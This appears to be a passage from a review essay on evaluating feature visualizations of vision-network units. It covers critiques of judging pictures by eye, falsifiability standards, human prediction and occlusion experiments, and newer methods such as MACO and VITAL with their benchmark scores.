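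Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment with 13 subjects was human-grounded because it used forced choice. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative", so it still measures how good an explanation seems. Kim (2021) writes more bluntly that "'users like the explanation' says nothing" in the lecture slides *Interpretability*.

Forward simulation is more informative because subjects can be wrong. Suppose 20 people each see a picture of a unit and two new photographs, and say which photograph activates the unit more. If the picture tells them nothing, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more will be right. A researcher's preference for one image over another has no correct answer to test it against.

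A functional score would have been the easiest improvement. Total variation, for example, could measure smoothness, but a low value would indicate a better picture only if someone had shown that people understand smoother pictures better. Network Dissection used a functional score, but to evaluate the units themselves rather than pictures of them.

### Interpretation before anyone looks

Later in 2017, Offert applied the phrase "I know it when I see it" to activation maximization. Offert wanted to explain why intuitive judgment fails, while other critics wanted to replace it with something more rigorous. People need something to look at to understand a network intuitively, and Offert argued that to provide it, researchers must reduce a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two or three and regularize the image search so that it does not return noise. Both steps already involve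 interpreting the network, and the finished picture may resemble a natural image even if no natural image corresponds to what the unit computes.

If Offert is right, a viewer who finds a synthesized image meaningful is partly judging the image prior. But Offert's argument doesn't show how large this effect is. A slight blur and a generator trained on photographs both count as "pre-interpretation", although only the generator can add a lawn to the image.

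Offert's main example came from Gabriel Goh, who used a learned generator to make images for a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography. The images the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought Yahoo had probably used such scenes as safe examples when training the classifier. Offert concluded that Yahoo had built a particular human idea of the opposite of pornography into the network.

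Yahoo had not released the training photographs, so this explanation was hard to check. Offert's own argument suggests another explanation, that the generator may simply produce landscapes easily. Running real photographs of hills and kitchens through the classifier would have helped to decide between the two, because the hills should score lower than the kitchens if the preference comes from the classifier.

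Offert advised researchers who need intuitive pictures to show many images instead of one. Yosinski and colleagues had already published nine images for every unit. Showing several images helps when a unit responds to several things, but images made with the same prior all share that prior's bias.

### Falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, directed the criticism at the vision papers. They wrote that many methods for studying single units make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties", and cited Erhan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, the 2013 Oxford paper, and Yosinski and colleagues, among others. This is unfair to the cited researchers who also took measurements, such as Zeiler and Fergus, and Mahendran and Vedaldi.

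Their analysis of what a picture can establish is stronger. They argue that pictures of a unit encourage viewers to assume that the picture is representative of what the unit does, that the unit has a definite role in the network, and that the unit is typical of the network.

For the first assumption, they borrow an example from a 2017 post by Huszár. If a unit responds to random static, a search for its best image may return a plain grey square. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence, because real ones contain about 600 heads. Similarly, grey may be the most probable value for every pixel of a static image, although no static image is all grey. The search can therefore be correct to return a grey square, even though the square gives a very misleading picture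 of what the unit responds to.

On the second assumption, Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a unit's response differs between classes. In one of their own experiments, they penalized selectivity during training and found that networks largely did not need it and sometimes performed better. A picture could therefore accurately depict a unit that the network hardly needs. The evidence is mixed, however. They also cite a study of language networks in which switching off the units most selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

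Visual inspection also makes it easy to pick favourable examples without meaning to. Suppose each candidate image for a unit in a middle layer has a 10% chance of resembling something recognizable, whatever the unit does. A researcher who makes 20 independent candidates will find at least one such image 88% of the time. The risk is greater for middle layers than for class units, because an image for a class unit has to match the named class.

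Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers turn intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They illustrate this with four versions, from very weak to strong, of a hypothesis about whether selective units matter for accuracy. A similar series for Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel might run as follows.

| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | The channel is fundamental to how the network sees grass |
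| Weak | Some photographs of grass excite the channel |
| Average | Replacing the grass in a photograph with sand lowers the channel's activation |
| Strong | If the channel responds to grass, sand and green carpet both lower its activation; if it responds to green texture, only sand does |

No experiment could refute the very weak version, because "fundamental" has no clear meaning. The weak version could be false, but it would be true of a great many channels. Only the strong version distinguishes the two explanations. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures supported the weak version and suggested the others.

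### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos still see a use for pictures. They call intuition essential and point out that one method can suggest a hypothesis for another to test. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they used an edited photograph to confirm the captioning mistake that their synthesized images had suggested.

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that pictures can be evidence in their own right. (Olah also co-wrote *Inceptionism* and *Feature Visualization*.) They describe interpretability as a young science that doesn't yet know which hypotheses to compare. A single number can be enough to choose between two known hypotheses, but it is little help in finding a new one. For example, physicists in the 1800s who compared the known explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics.

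Olah and Jermyn propose a test, called the "signal of structure", for observations that come without statistics. An observation passes if it contains structure too complex to be chance, and if that structure cannot have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object observed. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope pass, and would pass even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. Olah and Jermyn say the DeepDream pictures pass too.

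This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, because the arms on the dumbbells need an explanation however many pictures the researchers discarded. But the test shows only that there is some structure in the network, not which unit is responsible or what it responds to. The requirement to rule out other sources is also strict, and Olah and Jermyn exclude certain saliency maps because most of their structure comes from the photograph. For the same reason, the test cannot show that the network contains any detail a learned generator might have added, such as the grass under a lawn mower. It therefore supports the strange pictures of 2015 better than the realistic ones of 2016.

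The early researchers' stated aims also count in their favour. Doshi-Velez and Kim's first recommendation was that the evaluation should match the claim. A page of images may be enough to give the intuitions Yosinski and colleagues hoped to provide, or the first impression Springenberg and colleagues wanted. But the images were not enough to show that Springenberg and colleagues' reconstructions were more accurate than earlier ones.

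Demanding metrics too early also has drawbacks, because a metric can precisely measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn report that summary statistics made one of their techniques for learning directions look promising, but when they inspected the results, they found that the statistics were misleading. Samek and colleagues' file-size measure for heatmaps had a similar weakness.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a warning from human-computer interaction research that running user studies too early can lead researchers to abandon creative ideas or promote poor ones. It also cites the point that small changes in settings can generate thousands of explanations, too many to test on people. Yosinski and colleagues could hardly have run a user study on each of their 300 combinations of settings, but they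 could have scored them all automatically and tested the best few on people who didn't know the classes.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the argument that good standards will eventually emerge if researchers keep inventing methods, as happened in deep learning. They reply that falling error rates gave deep learning a clear sign of progress all along, and that research on explanations has no such sign. They mainly criticize methods meant to help users, rather than research whose main goal is to understand networks scientifically. Much of the early work on visualizing units had that scientific goal.

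### Whether practice changed

Practice changed slowly at first. Hadji and Wildes wrote in 2018 that empirical studies of how convolutional networks work had mostly been limited to visualizations. The calls had at least one direct link to later practice, since Kim co-authored the randomization tests that Adebayo and colleagues published that year.

The 2022 review provides the best evidence of a trend. It covers 312 papers that introduced methods for explaining models, published at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. From 2016 on, the anecdotal share fell and the quantitative share rose slightly, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers.

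These figures do not show that the calls caused the change, and more quantitative evaluation did not always mean better tests of faithfulness. One of the two properties researchers measured most often was "coherence", or agreement with what people already believe, so measuring it still tested plausibility.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", and read the 253 that matched. Of those 253, 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

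The figure of 128 papers for the whole field is almost certainly an underestimate. The search terms included "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", which is probably the most common phrase. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classified 82 studies in healthcare alone. Suh and colleagues' remarks on quality are more useful. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked subjects whether they found the explanation explainable.

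Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers published at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 11% claimed to include a user study, with no upward trend, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. At CVPR, a major computer vision conference, the 2025 figures were 19% and 62%, from at most 79 papers. The language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25, so its error rate may be as large as the 11% it measured for user studies. This survey and the earlier one that found 22% covered different conferences and counted differently, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Neither survey gives a separate figure for pictures of network units.

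Researchers' hypotheses may have improved more than their use of human subjects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to recent work that intervenes on a network's internal parts, and rates the hypotheses in that work as weakly to moderately falsifiable. They are more falsifiable than those in the earlier work Leavitt and Morcos criticized, but still fall short of the standard.

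Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had assumed without checking that their explanations were correct, because the explanations matched their expectations.

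## Experiments with human viewers, from 2020 to the present

In 2020, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen applied forward simulation, the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim had described, to pictures of units inside a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* compared images made with the Distill article's method to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. To their surprise, the photographs helped people more.

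### One trial

In a darkened room, the participant looks at a screen with nine images that strongly excite one channel of GoogLeNet on one side and nine that excite it very little on the other. In one condition, all 18 are synthesized, and in another they are all ImageNet photographs. Between the two sets are two new photographs, and the participant has to say which one excites the channel strongly and which hardly excites it.

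Suppose the strong side shows swirls of yellow next to black, and the weak side shows smooth grey surfaces. If the two new photographs show a wasp and a foggy lake, the participant should choose the wasp. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. The participant clicks 1, 2 or 3 under the chosen photograph to show how confident they are, and a green frame then marks the right answer. People who had never worked with networks were told that the images on the strong side were the "favorite images" of a computer program.

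Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels.

| Images shown at the sides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Synthesized | 82% ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92% ± 2 |

The synthesized images clearly contained information about the channels. With photographs, however, participants made fewer than half as many mistakes, felt more confident, and gave correct answers nearly four seconds faster.

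A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave the same ranking. The 13 participants with no experience of such networks did about as well as the rest. Accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesized images when participants saw only one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones. It was 91% and 72% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether hand-picked examples give too favourable an impression. The first experiment used 45 channels, nine of which the Distill article or the group itself had singled out as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these nine, but the difference was not significant. With only ten participants and nine such channels, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

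One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs. The group replied that the test should be about natural images because people want to know how a network handles them. This is reasonable, but a viewer who mistakes the water detector for a boat detector would still do well. The task therefore did little to test the supposed strength of synthesized images, which is separating the cause of an activation from what accompanies it.

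### Covering part of a photograph

The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested that supposed strength. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, choosing the position that lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that still excited it more.

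Both copies show the same scene, so a general resemblance to the reference images does not help the participant. The participant has to know which part of the scene matters, as in the test of painting out the boat. The main analysis covered 18 units of GoogLeNet and 250 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each kind of reference.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
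| Synthesized | 67% ± 4 |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

People can do better than chance without any reference images because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. The group calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose hidden area had less contrast. Workers who saw the synthesized images therefore scored only about four percentage points higher than rules that ignore the unit. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this small difference, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the workers.

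This is evidence against the claim that synthesized images are better at showing what causes an activation. It doesn't show that they are worse, since the photographs lost their advantage too. The square's fixed size also limits what the test can measure. If a square hides both a dog's eye and its fur, a picture that makes clear which of the two matters doesn't help viewers. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some of the difficulty came from the partly covered photographs rather than the references.

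### Nine networks and harder questions

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had mostly tuned the method's settings. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the 2020 task again, with nine networks and about 84 randomly chosen units from each. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

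To avoid choosing each network's settings by eye, the researchers stopped each search according to the activation it had reached and used a program to adjust how strongly the search rewarded differences among the images. They made no synthesized images for the two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, because they found no method they could justify.

For all the other networks, photographs helped people more than synthesized images. With photographs, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. One network, like those of Engstrom and colleagues, had learned to resist small changes to its input, and its synthesized images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary version. This supports the earlier observation that such networks give clearer pictures, but photographs of this network's preferred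 inputs still helped much more.

The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues, for two of the networks, made the two new photographs in each question slightly less extreme. These had previously come from the extreme ends of a unit's range. The new strong photograph still excited the unit more than about 99% of others did, yet accuracy with synthesized images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, so the weakness comes from showing extremes and not only from synthesizing them. People had learned something about what excites a unit most, but little about how it responds to other photographs.

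Even the scores on the easy questions overstate what people understood. In 2026, Colin and colleagues repeated the easy version with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, with 46.

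The likely reason is that people can answer by elimination. If the weak side is full of corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other must be the right answer, whatever the unit responds to. This shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, which makes their scores hard to compare. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer leads if each network's baseline is subtracted. The shortcut does not explain why photographs beat synthesized images, because they also did so in 2020, when participants saw no weak images.

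### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

A different test needs no human subjects. If a synthesized image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, using the Distill article's method to synthesize images for its output units. Output units suit the test because each has a known class.

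For every layer, they measured how well activations correlate between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between a synthesized image and photographs of its class. They then rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. For example, if the three correlations in some layer are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the synthesized image scores (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.25.

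The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, a synthesized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes are. Differences in the early layers would not matter much, because a picture can show a cat in unusual colours or without a background. Differences in the middle layers are more troubling, because the Distill article describes units there as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat.

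Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images. Their experiment supports this for one network and one method. Participants in 2020 had learned something from images made with the same method, so the experiment doesn't show that feature visualizations are uninformative. They recommend using the visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always viewing them alongside photographs. They also show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations unrelated to its normal behaviour on photographs.

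Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a perfect search could guarantee. Suppose a viewer knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation each produces. For any other image, the viewer can guess an activation halfway between the two and will be wrong by at most half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another possible unit with the same most and least exciting images for which the prediction is off by at least that much.

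Two very simple units show why. Each takes two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1:

f = (3x₁ − x₂ + 1)/4

g = (x₁ − 3x₂ + 3)/4

| Image (x₁, x₂) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The units f and g both respond most to (1, 0) and least to (0, 1), so their feature visualizations are identical. But f responds strongly to an all-white image and weakly to an all-black one, while g does the reverse. From the visualizations, a viewer can't even tell whether a unit's response to the white image is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues show that this weaker kind of prediction also fails for trained networks in general. Such predictions become possible if the viewer knows that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

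The proof rules out a guarantee, but the pictures can still be useful. Real units are not the worst possible ones, and viewers know, for example, that a unit that responds to one dog's ear will probably respond to another's. The argument also applies to photographs if viewers see only those that excite the unit most and least. It helps explain why accuracy fell so sharply in 2023 when the questions used less extreme images.

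Later researchers have treated these results as a reason for caution. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies directions in activation space rather than single units, cites the 2021 experiment for the finding that synthesized images offer little advantage over photographs. It also cites Geirhos and colleagues for doubts about the usefulness of synthesized images.

### Plausibility becomes a score

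Other researchers concluded that the pictures needed to be more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) noticed that on recent networks the Distill method produced images with far more fine detail than photographs contain. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, they introduced a method called MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave pattern in the image at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only for the patterns' positions.

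MACO sets the strength of every pattern from measurements of real photographs, whereas earlier researchers had chosen it by eye. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that also presents MACO, says that reliance on "tricks to generate interpretable images" had limited the use of feature visualization. MACO still needs random crops and noise, and the researcher must choose the size of each.

Fel and colleagues also proposed three scores for pictures of output units. The first, plausibility, measures how far a picture's activations inside the network are from those of photographs of its class. The second, the FID, compares a set of pictures with a set of photographs in a similar way. The third, transferability, is the share of pictures that other networks assign to the intended class. The table gives the results for one vision transformer, with VGG16 as the other network.

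| Score | MACO | Distill method |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance (lower is better) | 1,097 | 1,817 |
| FID (lower is better) | 241.7 | 257.8 |
| Transferability to VGG16 (higher is better) | 50% | 30% |

Visual plausibility could now be measured with numbers that other researchers could check, a real improvement on comparing images by eye. But the first two scores still measure resemblance to photographs. The group left out methods with a learned prior because they would inevitably score better. Those methods are also the most likely to mislead, so the two scores are a poor measure of faithfulness.

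The group's measurements show that naturalness and activation can conflict. When they removed the random crops and the noise, the activation of the chosen unit more than doubled, from 5.05 to 11.7, while the FID rose from 208 to 325. A researcher who picks the picture with the lowest FID is therefore giving up activation for a more natural look, although a higher activation doesn't make a picture more faithful, as the fooling images had shown.

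Fel and colleagues themselves raise the more serious objection that a picture revealing a spurious cue, something that accompanies a class in the training data by coincidence, may have to look unnatural and would then score worse. Suppose every training photograph of a lorry carries a faint, regular grid left by one brand of camera, and the network has learned to detect the grid. The most useful picture of the "lorry" unit would show little except the grid. Because it would look unlike any photograph of a lorry, it would do worse on both the plausibility score and the FID than a realistic picture of a lorry. MACO could not produce such a picture, because a regular grid concentrates its strength in a few wave patterns and MACO fixes the strength of every one. The scores are therefore least reliable when someone is looking for a fault in the network.

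The group also tested MACO on people, using a task similar to the 2021 one with covered photographs. They analysed answers from 174 participants, who saw MACO images, images made with the Distill method, or no images. Each participant answered 57 questions about output units in three networks. MACO images helped significantly more than the Distill method's images, which were not significantly better than no images. Someone who would be right half the time without images would be right about 67% to 72% of the time with MACO, depending on how the group displayed the images.

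How much this proves depends on where the squares were. In a pilot study, participants who saw no images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. The group then moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object. This made the task harder, but the units still represented classes such as peacock, broccoli and hot dog. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the synthesized image can often choose the photograph in which the peacock is less covered, and the word "peacock" might have helped just as much. The study did not test participants who were given the class name or photographs instead of synthesized images, so it shows that people recognize MACO's images more easily, but not that they learn more from them.

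### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) brought visualizations closer to photographs. Its method starts from 50 reference photographs, either of one class or cropped to patches that excite an inner unit. It then searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a distribution similar to those of the photographs, rather than one that maximizes a unit's activation, as previous methods did.

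The method sorts a channel's activations in the synthesized image and in the reference photographs, then matches them by rank, largest with largest. Suppose the channel has the values 0, 9, 1 and 8 at four positions in the synthesized image, and the photographs typically have 0, 1, 2 and 9. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 9, 1 and 2, so the second strongest response has to fall from 8 to 2. This discourages the repeated eyes and scattered fragments common in earlier pictures, unless photographs repeat them too. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the picture for a beak detector does not fill with grass.

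One measure was how often CLIP, an image-and-text network, identified the correct class. For ResNet-50, it did so for 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 7% of the Distill method's. For real photographs, the figure was 69%. This measure is limited because a method that returned a training photograph would score at least as well as VITAL.

Such scores also vary with the setup. In the VITAL experiments, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO pictures made for it. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other networks correctly classified between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made for a related version of ResNet. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so the figures do not contradict each other, but neither is a general rating of MACO.

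A measurement on 90 inner units is more informative about the units themselves. Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's response to synthesized images with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. A VITAL picture produced the higher activation in about 56% of comparisons, and a MACO picture in about 26%. VITAL's pictures therefore activate the units about as strongly as the best photographs do, even though the method does not directly maximize activation. The measurement does not show which parts of a picture are responsible.

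Fifty-eight people took part in the user study, which had three tasks:

| What participants saw | What they did | How the group scored it |
|---|---|---|
| A class name and a picture of that class | Rated how well they matched | 1 to 5 |
| A picture of an inner unit and the photograph crops that excite it most | Rated how well they matched | 1 to 5 |
| A picture of a class without its name | Described it in a word or short phrase | Similarity between the description and the class name, computed by a language model |

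VITAL did best in all three tasks. Görgün and colleagues point out that the first is biased, since participants know from the class name what they are supposed to see. The second has a different problem. Participants judged how much pictures of inner units resembled crops that strongly excite the unit, and VITAL makes its pictures by imitating such crops, so a high rating confirms that the imitation succeeded.

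The third task is the strongest because participants could answer incorrectly. The median similarity between their descriptions and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, so people can recognize what VITAL's pictures depict. The task can't establish whether the network uses everything in them, because a picture of a dog on grass would probably get the answer "dog" whether or not the unit responds to grass. The group also ran a separate multiple-choice study based on the 2021 procedure, and VITAL did best there too.

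Geirhos and colleagues had hoped that designers of new methods would check whether a network processes their pictures the way it processes photographs. VITAL would probably do well on that check because it adjusts a picture until the activations it produces resemble those of photographs, so a good result would be less informative about VITAL than about a method that had not aimed for that resemblance. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks clearly defined metrics.

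### Pointing and describing

Work published in 2026 has continued to pursue both better-looking pictures and better tests. Zhou and colleagues look for natural images that keep a unit's activation above a chosen level. They criticize recent methods that search for a text prompt and feed it to an image generator, because a prompt cannot express everything in an image and some of what excites the unit may be lost. Their method, EnergyDPS, does not use a prompt.

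Colin and colleagues showed that people could exploit the two-choice task, then replaced it with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants study a feature and then click where they think it occurs in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features were directions learned by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

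The group scored each click against a heatmap of where the feature was active. A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average activity and 100 if it lands on the most active spot. The features of a transformer trained on labelled photographs had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, trained without ImageNet's class labels, scored between 71 and about 80. Networks that performed better on tasks such as classification did not tend to score higher, though six networks are too few to rule out a connection.

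A program measured how well each description fitted the images that excite the feature, and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, averaging 3.68, but DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks and the lowest agreement between descriptions. Several people can evidently find a feature clear while each has a different idea of what it is, so asking viewers whether a picture makes sense to them is a poor test of whether they understand it.

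In both tasks, participants saw a MACO image of the feature with nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. Colin and colleagues did not test the MACO image separately, so the scores do not show whether it helped. They could test this by omitting the image for half of the participants.
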